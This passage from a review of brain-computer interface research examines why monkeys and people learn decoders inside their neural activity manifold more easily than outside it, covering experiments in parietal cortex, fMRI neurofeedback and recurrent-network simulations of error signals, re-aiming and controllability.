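A control experiment with RD provides simpler evidence for inputs. The cursor's sensitivity varied unpredictably from trial to trial, so his brain could not have prepared for it. His neural activity still diverged between short and long movements. The information that caused the divergence must have reached his brain after the movement began, almost certainly through his eyes. It need not have gone straight from visual areas to motor cortex, and the group leaves the source of the input open. The result was similar in another control, where RD moved to near and far targets with the same sensitivity, so the sensitivity setting itself was not responsible.

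These results are hard to reconcile with a motor cortex that runs entirely on its own during a movement, but they do not show that its activity can run in any order. Yin and colleagues suggest in their discussion that there are no constraints on the routes between points on the manifold, but they never asked the men to take an unusual route, and they do not cite the monkey experiment. In their data, the order hardly varied. Most trials began with the burst, switched to the steady phase after a similar time, and stayed there. The trials differed in how long the activity remained in the steady phase.

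Holding activity in place is easier than reversing it. In the circle example, stopping at (0, 1) takes an input of (−ω, 0), which cancels the local push and is half of what the reversal needs. Where the local push is already weak, as it seems to be in the steady phase, a small input is enough. Motor cortex could therefore depend on inputs throughout a movement and still have paths that are very difficult to reverse.

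Other researchers give inputs a larger role. In the preprint *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*, Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026) built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates. Brief outside inputs to these networks reproduced both the firing of individual neurons and the abrupt changes of state that the group had observed in the population. This shows that inputs could drive the sequence, and Schwartz and colleagues call them a "plausible agent", but it doesn't rule out that local connections could do the same.

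Athalye, Khanna and colleagues take a position between the two. They found that animals control a BCI with population dynamics that stay the same across different movements. In their model, which combines these dynamics with feedback, local connections carry the activity part of the way to the next command, so the population needs less outside input. On this account, a monkey that tries to reverse its usual sequences needs more outside input, which has to supply all the drive and also overcome the effect of the local connections.

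If inputs to motor cortex set the order of its activity, the cause of the monkeys' failure would lie elsewhere in the brain. The animals would have been unable to reorder those inputs, perhaps because the areas that send them follow fixed sequences of their own. Recording those areas during the same challenge would help to locate the constraint, as would stimulating motor cortex directly and checking whether its activity returns to the usual path.

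## Tests in other brain areas and in people

Almost all the evidence for a manifold limit described so far comes from one collaboration's studies of a few monkeys with electrodes in motor cortex. Motor cortex might be unusual because it connects fairly directly to the muscles and a lifetime of arm movements may have fixed its activity patterns. Three studies from other laboratories, two of them in people, examined other parts of the brain. All three report that existing activity patterns are easier to use than new ones, but each defines "existing" differently.

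### Monkeys controlling parietal neurons

The earliest of the three, *Volitional Control of Neural Activity Relies on the Natural Motor Repertoire* (Hwang, Bailey and Andersen, 2013), predates the 2014 experiment and doesn't use the idea of a manifold. Moritz and colleagues had shown in 2008 that monkeys could use arbitrarily chosen motor cortex neurons to stimulate their own paralysed wrist muscles. This suggested that engineers could assign a neuron any job, whatever it normally does. Hwang and colleagues tested this assumption at Caltech in the parietal reach region, an area further back in the brain whose neurons fire according to where the animal plans to reach.

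Each session began with ordinary reaches. A light flashed at one of two opposite locations, and after about 1.3 seconds the monkey reached to where the light had been. In the BCI trials the monkey did not reach. The decoder placed the cursor at one of the two locations depending on whether one neuron's firing rate during the delay exceeded a threshold. At first the rule matched the neuron's natural preference. The group then reversed the rule, so the neuron had to fire more for the location for which it normally fired less.

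A monkey could manage this by changing that one neuron, or by re-aiming, which here means planning a reach to the side opposite the light. The neuron that controls the cursor behaves the same way in both cases. The group therefore looked at other neurons on the electrodes that had no effect on the cursor. Re-aiming should reverse their preferences too, whereas retuning a single neuron should leave them alone. For each neuron they calculated

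index = ½ (1 − d_reversed / d_natural)

where d is the neuron's firing rate for one location minus its rate for the other, under the reversed or the natural rule. An unchanged preference gives 0, a complete reversal gives 1, and a neuron that no longer distinguishes the locations gives 0.5.

Monkey Y learned the reversed rule gradually over ten days. When tested with new neurons and three new pairs of locations, he exceeded 80 percent correct in the first session for two of the pairs. This quick transfer is hard to explain if he had to retune each neuron from scratch. In his successful trials, 74 of 124 uninvolved neurons had an index above 0.5, with a median of 0.70, compared with a median of 0.38 in failed trials.

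Monkey G did much worse. After more than 5,000 trials he was right only 57 percent of the time, barely above chance. In his successful trials, 22 of his 32 uninvolved neurons also reversed, which shows that the neurons were coupled but not that he had found a re-aiming strategy. Neurons that share an input fluctuate together, so selecting trials in which one neuron happened to reverse also selects trials in which its neighbours did. He improved when the group kept the reversed rule but also reversed the feedback, so that the cursor for a correct response appeared opposite the light.

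A harder task required one neuron to keep its preference while a second reversed, so aiming at the opposite side no longer worked. Only monkey Y attempted this, and he exceeded 80 percent correct in 9 of 14 sessions. The group compared the neurons' activity during the task with their activity when he planned reaches in eight directions. In one session, the activity for the first light matched a reach planned 45 degrees anticlockwise from it, and the activity for the second matched a reach planned 135 degrees anticlockwise. They also found matching reaches in the other successful sessions.

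Activity in the uninvolved neurons supported this explanation. When the two controlling neurons indicated one of the matching directions, the others indicated the same direction in 30 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent during ordinary reaches. Both figures are low because about four neurons can't reliably identify one of eight directions. Random guessing would give 12.5 percent.

Hwang and colleagues also cite work on the frontal eye field, an area that helps direct the eyes. A monkey that learned to raise the activity of a neuron there shifted its attention to the place the neuron responds to, which again suggests that the animal used the area's normal function to control the neuron.

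The monkeys in the Caltech study could solve every task by re-aiming, so the results show that they preferred existing patterns, not that they were unable to produce others. A decoder that no planned reach could satisfy would have been a stronger test, but the group thought it would be very hard to build because it requires knowing every pattern the area can naturally produce.

### A person who could describe her strategy

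Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech later attempted that test with a volunteer who had been paralysed for six years by an injury to her upper spinal cord (Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2019, *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex*). Surgeons had implanted an electrode array in her anterior intraparietal area, a part of parietal cortex involved in planning hand movements.

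An experimenter can tell a person what to imagine and ask what she did, but can't do this with a monkey. A monkey that produces an apparently new pattern might only be thinking about moving its toes. The group asked the woman to attempt only movements of her right wrist and to report after each trial which direction she had tried.

The first experiment repeated the reversed rule with one neuron. The participant scored 89 percent with the natural rule. With the reversed rule, she scored 21 percent over the first two sessions and the first block of the third. A score so far below chance means that she was mostly still aiming at the target, as she reported, although she also tried other strategies, such as imagining faster movements. During the third session she discovered that aiming the opposite way worked best, and her score averaged 84 percent from then on.

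Of 281 recorded neurons that did not control the cursor, 91 distinguished the two targets under the natural rule, and 80 of these reversed their preference when she changed her strategy. Her spoken reports, her improvement and the reversal in these neurons all suggest that she consciously re-aimed. Together they are the clearest evidence of a strategy in any of the BCI studies discussed here.

In the second experiment, two neurons controlled the cursor. The decoder drew a straight boundary through the plane of their firing rates, and the activity for each target had to fall on the correct side. After the boundary was changed, it split each target's usual activity roughly in half, so aiming at the targets gave results near chance. But it separated the activity for another pair of directions. If the targets were up and down, for instance, she might succeed by aiming left for one and right for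 the other. She averaged 78 percent over 15 sessions, compared with 88 percent before the change.

The third experiment required activity that no strategy could produce, and she failed to learn it. Sakellaridi and colleagues conclude that the area could use only its existing structure within about an hour of training, but they accept that much longer training might produce new patterns.

The task made new patterns hard to discover. The participant saw only the start and end positions of the cursor, whereas the Pittsburgh monkeys could watch it move and correct it along the way. She was also told to use only her wrist, which ruled out strategies that might have worked, such as imagining a shoulder movement. Her failure is therefore evidence about what she could do with attempted wrist movements, and she was the only participant.

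The limit in this study has more to do with the repertoire than with a flat manifold. If two neurons prefer different wrist directions, their average firing rates for eight directions form a loop when plotted on a plane. The participant can produce activity on either side of a boundary that cuts through the loop by choosing different directions, but no direction will move the activity across a boundary that passes outside the loop. A flat manifold fitted to the two neurons would exclude neither boundary, because their activity already varies in both dimensions of the plane. Golub and colleagues had similarly found that the repertoire limited their monkeys more tightly than the manifold did.

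### Steering an avatar from inside a scanner

In *Learning along the manifold of human brain activity via real-time neurofeedback*, Busch, Fincke and colleagues (2024) tested the manifold idea directly in 20 people at Yale. They used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen rather than spikes. These changes lag behind neural activity by several seconds, and each measurement covers a block of tissue a few millimetres across that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If half the neurons in a block become more active and half less, the scanner may detect no change.

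The signal is also slow. The scanner produced one brain image every two seconds, a period that spans 44 of the Pittsburgh group's time bins, so a typical trial of about 20 seconds gave only ten images. Bayones and colleagues place population dynamics at a scale between single spikes and signals such as functional MRI. A manifold of brain images therefore differs from a manifold of neurons, even if both limit learning.

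In the first session, participants used a joystick to guide an avatar through a virtual environment. The group used a method called T-PHATE to estimate a curved, 20-dimensional manifold from activity in brain regions associated with navigation. T-PHATE links brain images that are similar or close in time and arranges them so that well-connected images lie near one another. A neural network then learned to place new images in this arrangement while the participant was still in the scanner.

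In later sessions, brain activity controlled the avatar's turning angle. The computer initially gave the decoded angle a weight of 20 percent, then raised or lowered the weight according to performance. The learning score was the change in this weight over a session.

All participants first used a decoder based on the manifold component with the most variance. In the next two sessions, they used decoders based on the components with the second-most and the least variance, in an order balanced across participants. They showed significant learning with the two higher-variance decoders but not with the lowest-variance one. A 2025 preprint from the same project, *Accelerated learning of a noninvasive human brain-computer interface via manifold geometry*, likewise reports that participants regained control after a change that respected the manifold but not after one that didn't. According to SciTechDaily,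 the study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* on 9 June 2026.

This study had 20 participants, each serving as their own comparison, so it provides better evidence about people in general than the monkey experiments do about monkeys. But its "off-manifold" decoder, as the 2024 paper defines it, uses the manifold's lowest-ranked component, which is still one of the manifold's 20 coordinates. By the 2014 definition, this would be a within-manifold perturbation, not an outside-manifold one, and it relies on a weak direction, which Sadtler had taken care to avoid.

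Noise is therefore a serious alternative explanation. If the weakest component mostly reflects measurement noise, the avatar turns more or less at random and the participant gets little useful feedback. The 2024 paper doesn't report checking whether the three components were equally reliable or equally difficult to control at the start. A fairer comparison would match the components for reliability and for initial difficulty, as the Pittsburgh group did for difficulty with its decoders. It would also include a decoder that uses activity the embedding leaves out.

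Bayones and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods, which produce curved embeddings like this one, can distort the geometry of the data and need validation. The distances and directions in the embedding may therefore partly reflect the algorithm. An advantage in learning is some evidence that the embedding captures something real, but it can't show that a flat subspace would have missed the same information.

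### What carries over from motor cortex

The three studies make it unlikely that the preference for existing patterns occurs only in motor cortex or only in the Pittsburgh laboratories' experiments. The specific limit found in 2014 has much less support elsewhere, because the experiments tested different things.

| Study | Existing structure | Practice with a decoder that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
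| 2014 monkeys | Flat subspace, ten dimensions | Up to about an hour and a half |
| Hwang and colleagues | Activity of one or two neurons during planned reaches | Not tested |
| Sakellaridi and colleagues | Activity during attempted wrist movements | About an hour |
| Busch and colleagues | Curved embedding, 20 dimensions | About 40 minutes, using its weakest component |

The number of dimensions used in one study does not apply to another, because 10 and 20 were settings for different analyses of different signals. The studies in which one or two neurons controlled the interface had no comparable number. None of the three studies repeated the stepwise training that helped monkeys learn outside-manifold decoders over a week or more.

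The Swanson School of Engineering's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026) presents the Yale study as the first to extend these ideas to the human brain. The Yale study is the first of these studies to build a human decoder from an estimated manifold, but Sakellaridi and colleagues had already tested a closely related limit in one person. The article relies on Aaron Batista, whose endorsement is informed but not independent because he helped lead the 2014 study and wrote a commentary on the Yale study.

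Learning may also change brain activity differently in people than in monkeys. In Busch's successful sessions, the component that controlled the avatar accounted for a growing share of the variance. Golub and colleagues found no significant increase in variance along the new control space in monkeys. Another human study, *De novo brain-computer interfacing deforms manifold of populational neural activity patterns*, used electroencephalography, which records electrical activity through the scalp. It found that learning stretched the manifold when the decoder stayed fixed, but not when the experimenters constantly recalibrated it.

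Stretching could mean that people produced stronger patterns than before, which would contradict a strict version of reassociation, or that they used their most extreme existing patterns more often. The measurements are too coarse to distinguish these possibilities because each one combines the activity of a vast number of neurons.

Some recent animal experiments used other brain areas or species but did not compare decoders inside and outside a manifold. In *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* (2025), two monkeys learned to control a rotated cursor in three dimensions. A rotation leaves the control space unchanged, so the experiment cannot test whether learning is harder outside the manifold. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026), ten mice moved a reward port towards themselves by activating one neuron in motor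 cortex, while a microscope tracked a median of 481 cells. As in Fetz's early work, rewarding one cell constrains only one axis of neural space.

Another mouse experiment comes closer to a suitable design. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, mice rotated a striped pattern on a screen using two groups of neurons in retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain. One group turned the pattern clockwise and the other turned it back, so the mice had to activate the groups differently. An experimenter could compare pairs of groups that normally vary in opposition with pairs that normally rise and fall together, matched for initial difficulty, and see which pairs the mice learn to control.

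## Network simulations of why some decoders are hard to learn

Recordings from motor cortex can't show which connections in the brain changed while an animal learned a decoder. In a simulated network, researchers can hold some connections fixed, let others change, and check whether outside-manifold decoders are harder to learn than within-manifold ones. Most of these simulations use a recurrent network, whose units receive outside input and send signals to one another. The recurrent connections represent the wiring of motor cortex, and the input connections represent input from the rest of the brain. Each connection has a weight, which sets its strength.

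Several models reproduce the 2014 result, but they differ in which connections change during an hour of practice and in what makes an outside-manifold decoder hard to learn.

### How much rewiring a new manifold would take

An obvious possibility is that new patterns require more new wiring. Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, built networks of 1,000 spiking neurons whose activity varied mainly in two dimensions. They achieved this by composing the weights from two smaller matrices:

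W = KΦ

Φ reads two hidden variables out of the activity, and K feeds them back to the neurons. Every neuron receives a mixture of the same two variables, so the activity stays close to the plane spanned by the two columns of K, which is the network's intrinsic manifold.

A within-manifold change rotates or swaps the axes inside the plane. In symbols, K becomes KQ and Φ becomes QᵀΦ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, so QQᵀ is the identity. The new weights are

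W′ = KQQᵀΦ = KΦ = W

A within-manifold change does not require any rewiring. An outside-manifold change shuffles the neurons with a permutation P, so the connectivity matrix W becomes W′ = PWPᵀ, which is usually very different from W.

In the earlier example with three units, units 1 and 3 rise and fall together and unit 2 varies separately. If the columns of K are the two factors and Φ is Kᵀ, units 1 and 3 excite each other with weight 0.5, and neither is connected to unit 2. Swapping the factors doesn't change these connections, but swapping units 2 and 3 requires the network to lose the link between units 1 and 3 and form one between units 1 and 2.

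Wärnberg and Kumar checked the algebra by building such networks in three standard ways. The weights before and after a within-manifold swap were highly correlated. After an outside-manifold swap, which exchanged the roles of the first and last 500 neurons, the correlation was close to zero, as it would be for two unrelated networks. They proposed that outside-manifold learning is slow because so many synapses have to change.

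This account doesn't fully explain within-manifold learning. If the wiring stays the same, the network behaves as it did before, so something outside it must produce the new match between patterns and movements. The simulations also compare networks only before and after learning, so they don't show how an animal learns from trial to trial.

In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (2021), Feulner and Clopath raise a more damaging objection. They re-ran the simulations and got the same result, but traced it to how Wärnberg and Kumar had introduced the change. Altering K alters the loop that feeds the hidden variables back, so it rewires the network before learning starts, whereas changing a decoder on a computer does not change the monkey's synapses. When Feulner and Clopath started from the intact network and changed only the output it had to produce, the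 weight changes were small for both kinds of perturbation.

Part of the reason may be that a network doesn't need to rebuild its whole manifold to control a cursor. In Feulner and Clopath's simulations, performance was good once the new activity overlapped by about 40 percent with the decoder's ten dimensions.

### When the error signal is wrong

Feulner and Clopath attribute the difficulty to the information that guides the rewiring. Their network had 800 units and steered a cursor towards six targets through a ten-dimensional decoder. They then changed the decoder and retrained only the network's recurrent weights for 80 trials.

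To improve, the network must raise or lower each unit's firing according to how that unit affects the cursor. The only feedback is the error in the cursor's velocity, which is two numbers, and the network must convert these into 800 separate corrections. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Feulner and Clopath first gave 20 networks the correct conversion, calculated from the decoder itself. The networks then learned within- and outside-manifold decoders equally well, with similar amounts of weight change.

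Because a brain has no access to the decoder, the researchers degraded the error signal that the networks learned from. They either added noise to the conversion of errors into corrections for each unit, or sent corrections to only some of the units. At intermediate levels of degradation, the networks learned within-manifold decoders better than outside-manifold ones. The same happened when only some of the connections could change.

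In the most realistic version, the network had to work out the conversion for itself. It used the new decoder for 50 trials without learning, and a regression then estimated how each unit's activity went with the cursor's velocity. For a cursor that moves along a line, with decoder weights d, this can be written out:

correct signal ∝ d

estimated signal ∝ Cd

C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the units naturally vary together. Multiplying by C removes any part of the decoder that lies outside the manifold, because the activity never varies there and the regression therefore can't estimate that part.

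With three units and the outside-manifold decoder (1, 1, 0)/√2, the correct signal changes units 1 and 2 and leaves unit 3 alone. If activity varies equally along both factors, the estimated signal is proportional to (1, 2, 1), so it changes unit 3 as much as unit 1, although unit 3 has no effect on the cursor. The share of the decoder's squared length inside the manifold is 0.75, and the cosine of the angle between the two signals is the square root of that share, 0.87. If the share were 0.04, the cosine would be 0.2.

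The simulated networks recovered with within-manifold decoders, though some recovered much better than others, and failed with outside-manifold ones. More observation did little to improve the estimates, which were almost as good after 6 trials as after 50. This makes sense if the network's natural activity does not contain the missing information.

The complete failure probably exaggerates what this account implies for monkeys. With 800 units, a random direction has on average 1.25 percent of its squared length inside the manifold, compared with 11 percent for 90 units. Feulner and Clopath report that their outside-manifold decoders normally cut the cursor's velocity to about a tenth, which is what a 1.25 percent share of squared length would give. The Pittsburgh group had screened out decoders that barely responded to the monkey's usual activity.

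The model also differs from the monkeys during washout, when the old decoder returns. A network with a misleading error signal keeps changing its activity in unhelpful directions, so it should make errors during washout. The monkeys showed no such after-effect following outside-manifold sessions. Feulner and Clopath suggest that some other mechanism stops learning when the feedback is invalid, but their model doesn't include one.

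It also does not fully explain why practice in steps worked. With three intermediate decoders, the networks could learn a useful signal at each step if they started that step already well trained on the previous one. When they had to rely on their own estimates throughout, small errors at one step made the next estimate worse, and the networks fell further behind. The monkeys may have avoided this because the experimenters kept them on each step until they performed well.

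### Gradients and the direction of learning

Another explanation places the learning in motor cortex but doesn't require a faulty error signal. It assumes the network learns by gradient descent, in which each weight changes in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the error. In simulations, these networks can eventually learn both types of decoder, but the gradient is smaller for outside-manifold decoders.

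The reason is easiest to see by following one small step of learning. Let J describe how the activity responds to a small change in each weight, D the decoder, e the error in the cursor's velocity and η the size of the step:

change in weights = η JᵀDᵀe

change in velocity = η DJJᵀDᵀe

Changing one unit's incoming weights affects that unit first, and the network's connections then spread the effect, largely along patterns in which the units already vary together. JJᵀ can therefore be large inside the manifold and small outside it. As an invented example, suppose JJᵀ is 1 inside and 0.01 outside, and the cursor moves along a line. A decoder entirely inside the manifold then learns at rate 1. A decoder with a share of 0.75 inside learns at a rate of about 0.75, and one with a share of 0.04 learns at about 0.05, roughly twenty times more slowly than the first.

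On this account, learning slows down at the edge of the manifold but does not stop. This agrees with the success of training over several days, and with the 2014 experiment, where some "outside" decoders were learnable because they partly overlapped with the manifold. It also implies that the share of a decoder lying inside the manifold should predict learning better than the labels "inside" and "outside" do. Feulner and Clopath saw a weak version of the effect, with slightly slower outside-manifold learning, when they replaced their training method with a more biologically plausible one and kept the correct error signal.

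The equations assume that the animal knows D, which it doesn't. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes et al., 2022) compares two ways the brain could learn without knowing D. In supervised learning, the brain uses an internal estimate of how each neuron affects the cursor. In reinforcement learning, it has no such estimate and learns from whether small variations in activity improve the outcome. Reinforcement learning tends to follow the true gradient, whereas supervised learning follows the brain's estimate of the gradient, including any errors in that estimate.

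With the earlier decoder (1, 1, 0)/√2, an animal that still relies on its estimate from the intuitive decoder will try to correct errors by driving units 1 and 3, while one that learns by trial and reward should begin to favour units 1 and 2, as far as its wiring allows. Because the experimenter knows the decoder, they can use the direction in which activity drifts to infer which learning rule the animal is using. Portes and colleagues derived a measure based on this idea and showed, in simulated BCI experiments, that it could distinguish the two rules using data an experimenter could plausibly collect.

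The recordings may not identify a single learning algorithm. The conference abstract *identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain machine interfaces* (2025) compares available data with the changes that several candidate algorithms produce, and concludes that monkeys use a combination. Some of the variance fits none of the algorithms. Hennig, Oby and colleagues also argue that describing learning as optimising an objective leaves out features of real neural populations. For example, neural variability stays much the same throughout learning, even where an optimised network might be expected to reshape it.

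### Re-aiming with a handful of commands

Motor cortex contains trillions of synapses, so an animal that had to find the right weights by trial and error would need an enormous number of trials. Yet monkeys learn a within-manifold decoder in a few hundred. *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control* therefore keeps every connection fixed and assumes that the animal learns only by re-aiming.

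In the model, a command θ is a short list of numbers, such as the direction and speed of an intended movement. It sets the firing of upstream neurons, which drive a recurrent network that represents motor cortex. For each target, a computer searches for the θ that leads, after one second, to network activity the decoder converts into the required output. A penalty on upstream firing prevents commands from being unlimited in strength.

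The central idea survives in a much simpler, linear version. Let U convert commands into motor cortex activity and D convert activity into cursor velocity, so the outputs within reach are

v = DUθ, with |θ| ≤ 1

Suppose that commands can have a length of at most 1, and that the matrix DU has singular values 2 and 0.2, so it doubles commands along one axis and shrinks them to a fifth along another. A target output at distance 1 on the first axis needs a command of length 0.5, which is within the limit. A target at the same distance on the second axis needs a command of length 5, but the strongest command allowed moves the output only 0.2. The reachable outputs form a long, thin ellipse, and a new decoder changes its shape. A decoder that relies mostly on activity outside the manifold flattens or shrinks the ellipse.

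The full simulation tested 100 within-manifold and 100 outside-manifold decoders. With two command variables, the best commands worked well for within-manifold decoders and poorly for outside-manifold ones. Letting the search use more command variables improved performance with outside-manifold decoders. Learning over several days could therefore consist of discovering commands that the animal doesn't normally use for the task. The resulting activity would look new to an experimenter who had estimated the manifold while only two commands varied, even though no synapse in motor cortex had changed. Oby and colleagues had instead suspected that new connections produced the new activity.

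The basic contrast provides only limited evidence. One eLife reviewer, who otherwise praises the work, describes the contrast as "to be expected based on the model assumptions". If learning can only recombine the commands that produced the manifold, it will struggle to leave the manifold.

A less obvious prediction, which provides a better test, is that with a new decoder the cursor should move well towards targets in one direction and poorly towards those opposite. Firing rates can't fall below zero, so stronger commands tend to raise activity overall, and the reachable patterns form something like a cone around an average pattern. The decoder converts this average into a push in some direction. In the simulations, the cursor's fastest progress towards a target fell as the angle between the target and the direction of this push grew (r = −0.66). The same was true in 46 within-manifold sessions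 from three monkeys (r = −0.41), where the relationship accounts for about 17 percent of the variation. The relationship disappeared from the simulations when firing rates could be negative.

This is a success for the model, since the 2014 experiment wasn't designed to look for such a bias. But an animal that reassociates a fixed repertoire by any method would probably show the same bias, because it comes from the patterns available. The bias is therefore weak evidence about whether the animal finds those patterns by searching among a few commands.

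Re-aiming also explains a result that had seemed to count against it. When experimenters rotate the directions in which only some neurons push the cursor, those neurons change their preferred directions more than the others do. In the model, the same difference appears when re-aiming uses more than two command variables, even though no learning signal goes to any particular neuron. The difference therefore need not mean that the brain identified the affected neurons and retuned them individually.

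The model describes the best commands but doesn't explain how an animal finds them. The paralysed volunteer who reported aiming the opposite way found hers by deliberately trying different ones. A monkey could do something similar, or it could adjust its commands without being aware of a strategy.

### Feedback and controllability

In real cursor control, the monkey watches the cursor and corrects its movement, which a re-aiming command held constant for a second does not allow. A 2026 model adds this feedback. A recurrent network receives the target's position, a signal to start, and the remaining distance between cursor and target, and a decoder turns the network's activity into cursor velocity. The modellers first trained all the network's connections on the task. They then measured an eight-dimensional manifold and created perturbed decoders much as the Pittsburgh group had, including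 the screening for speed.

They then froze the recurrent weights and retrained only the input weights for 200 trials. The table gives the medians.

| With only input weights changing | Within-manifold | Outside-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Decoders tested | 170 | 135 |
| Share of the lost success rate recovered | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Learning speed | 24 | 12 |
| Time to target, in simulation steps | 441 | 554 |
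| Similarity of activity covariance before and after (1 = identical) | 0.97 | 0.94 |

As in the monkeys, the activity stayed mostly within the original manifold, and the units continued to vary together in much the same way. Learning speeds varied widely around the medians. For most within-manifold decoders they ranged from 8 to 50, so some were learned more slowly than the typical outside-manifold decoder.

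The monkeys' results had a similar spread, and the measures in the 2014 study explained only part of it. In the feedback model, this spread comes from differences in controllability, which is how easily inputs can push the activity in a given direction while the network's own connections also act on it.

Consider two factors, both inside the manifold, that follow the same kind of rule:

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ

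Here a is the fraction of its value that a factor keeps from one step to the next, and b is how strongly the input u affects it. With a steady input, the factor settles at bu/(1 − a). Suppose factor 1 has a = 0.9 and b = 1, and factor 2 has a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Holding factor 1 at a value of 1 takes an input of 0.1. Holding factor 2 at the same value takes an input of 2.5, which is 25 times as much. A decoder that reads factor 2 is entirely within the manifold, but the animal may be unable to supply enough input to use it well.

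Neural activity is also harder to produce when it must follow a path that runs against the network's natural dynamics, as in the failed attempts to make monkeys reverse a sequence of activity. A decoder is therefore easy to learn if it needs activity along directions that inputs can drive strongly, in an order that the network's connections help produce.

The simulated networks were nonlinear, so their controllability varied with the network's state. The modellers calculated it at at least 300 points along the activity's usual paths and found only a few easily controlled directions at each point. They then measured how much each decoder overlapped with those directions, scaling the results so that the intuitive decoder's overlap was 1. The median overlap was 0.71 for within-manifold decoders and 0.29 for outside-manifold decoders.

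A statistical model explained learning using two predictors, this overlap and how much feedback had to change the flow of activity. On decoders left out of the fit, it explained about 52 percent of the variance in learning speed and 69 percent in recovery. Models based on angles and variances explained 19 to 26 percent of the variance in speed and 35 to 41 percent in recovery. Both predictors also mattered within each class of decoder. However, the change in flow can only be measured after the network has learned, so it partly describes the learning it is supposed to explain. Of the two, an experimenter could use only the overlap to identify an easy decoder beforehand.

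Most of the improvement with within-manifold decoders depended on changing how the network responded to the target, which is close to re-aiming, rather than on changing the feedback weights. When only the feedback weights could change, median recovery fell to 0.22.

### Separating controllability from the manifold

In most of these networks, directions that are easy to control also carry a lot of natural activity, so either property could explain the difference in learning. The modellers separated these properties by adding a second network, a controller, which converted the cursor error into signals for the first network. Some controllers sent 4 signals and others sent 12.

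When the controller had 4 output signals, outside-manifold decoders remained harder to learn, even if it was given more adjustable weights. With 12 signals, the networks learned both kinds of decoder well. The activity during the original task had a similarly low dimension in every version, and the outside-manifold decoders were just as far outside the manifold. In these simulations, the manifold therefore predicts learning only when it coincides with what the inputs can control.

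When the recurrent weights could change instead, the difference between the two kinds of decoder disappeared. With 35 decoders of each kind, the networks recovered almost completely from both, and their activity changed much more than the monkeys' did. A restricted version with about 800 adjustable weights, compared with 700 for input learning, still learned both kinds equally well, so recurrent learning did not succeed simply because it had more weights to adjust.

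The modellers conclude that learning within a session probably changes the inputs to motor cortex rather than its internal wiring. The evidence is suggestive but depends on how the recurrent weights are trained. Feulner and Clopath changed only recurrent weights and still found a large difference between learning within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders, because their network had to learn its own error signal. Their within-manifold results also fit reassociation better than the alternatives.

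A preserved repertoire of neural activity doesn't rule out rewiring within motor cortex either. *Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning* describes a model of premotor and motor cortex that adapts to a rotated cursor. An average weight change of 1 to 2 percent was enough, whether it happened inside these areas or upstream, and in both cases the way units varied together could stay largely the same. Adapting to a rotated cursor is easier than learning most changed decoders, so the BCI task might require larger changes.

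### Memory traces without a memory mechanism

Researchers have also used simulations to study what remains after learning. When the monkeys returned to the intuitive decoder, their neural activity remained better suited to the decoder they had just learned than it had been before learning. Losey and colleagues distinguish this memory trace from the memory, which may be stored elsewhere.

A network of 400 units reproduces the trace without a dedicated memory mechanism. The modellers trained it by gradient descent on the intuitive decoder, then on a within-manifold one, then on the intuitive one again, with cursor feedback delayed by 120 milliseconds. Traces appeared consistently across eight networks and ten changed decoders. They vanished when the modellers reset the weights after the middle stage, so they depended on what the network had learned during that stage.

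When they then brought the changed decoder back, networks with larger traces did better with it than they had the first time. The uniform shift in preparatory activity that Sun and colleagues found in monkeys also appeared in these networks, but its size was unrelated to the improvement. A shift like this can therefore arise from learning without being a label that helps the animal retrieve a memory.

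In the simulations, traces were larger after outside-manifold learning, because the networks forgot more of the within-manifold decoders when they returned to the intuitive one. Nobody has looked for this in monkeys that have mastered an outside-manifold decoder over several days. When the network received an extra input that identified the decoder in use, its traces shrank, but it was better at returning to the changed decoder. A monkey that can tell its decoders apart, perhaps by the colour of the cursor as in the Berkeley experiment, might therefore remember a decoder well but show hardly any trace of it.

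Because these networks could change both their input and their recurrent weights, the traces don't indicate where the learning happens in the brain.

### Recordings that could separate the accounts

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a result, but not that the brain uses it. At least three mechanisms are sufficient to produce the main result here. Simulations are more informative when they rule something out, as Feulner and Clopath's did with the claim that outside-manifold learning must require more rewiring, or when they make different predictions about measurements nobody has taken.

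| Account | What changes | What should best predict learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned error signal | Connections within motor cortex | How well the decoder lines up with natural activity |
| Gradient descent | Connections within motor cortex | How strongly small weight changes affect the cursor |
| Re-aiming | Upstream commands | The range of outputs that available commands can reach |
| Feedback control | Inputs to motor cortex | Controllability along the decoder |

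Blocking synaptic change in motor cortex would be the most direct intervention. Feulner and Clopath predict that this would impair learning with both kinds of decoder, whereas learning by re-aiming alone should still work. The feedback account is harder to test this way because input connections end on neurons in motor cortex, so a drug applied there could also block changes in those connections. If learning still succeeded, that would suggest changes further upstream, for example in the cerebellum.

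Researchers could also measure the connections directly. Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues (2025), in *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning*, draw on experiments that combine a BCI with all-optical circuit mapping, which uses light both to activate neurons and to observe how others respond. This lets researchers track how connections change as an animal learns. Judging by its title, the paper attributes some of the learning to the local circuit, which a pure re-aiming account would not allow. To address the manifold question, such an experiment would need to compare within- and outside-manifold decoders in the same animals.

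Recording upstream areas and motor cortex together would help distinguish the accounts in which inputs to motor cortex change. If monkeys re-aim, upstream activity during the new task should match the activity for some other intended movement, and it should change before or along with activity in motor cortex. If they change how feedback reaches motor cortex, the same visual error should evoke a different response there after learning, which experimenters could test by making the cursor jump unexpectedly before and after.

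The controllability explanation needs to be tested with a prediction made in advance. An experimenter could estimate controllability from a morning's recordings, or more directly by stimulating motor cortex and measuring which activity patterns respond most. The experimenter could then choose pairs of within-manifold decoders that match in angle, natural variance and initial difficulty but differ in controllability. If the monkeys consistently learned the more controllable decoder of each pair faster, the feedback model would have predicted a difference in learning speed that cannot be predicted from the manifold's geometry.

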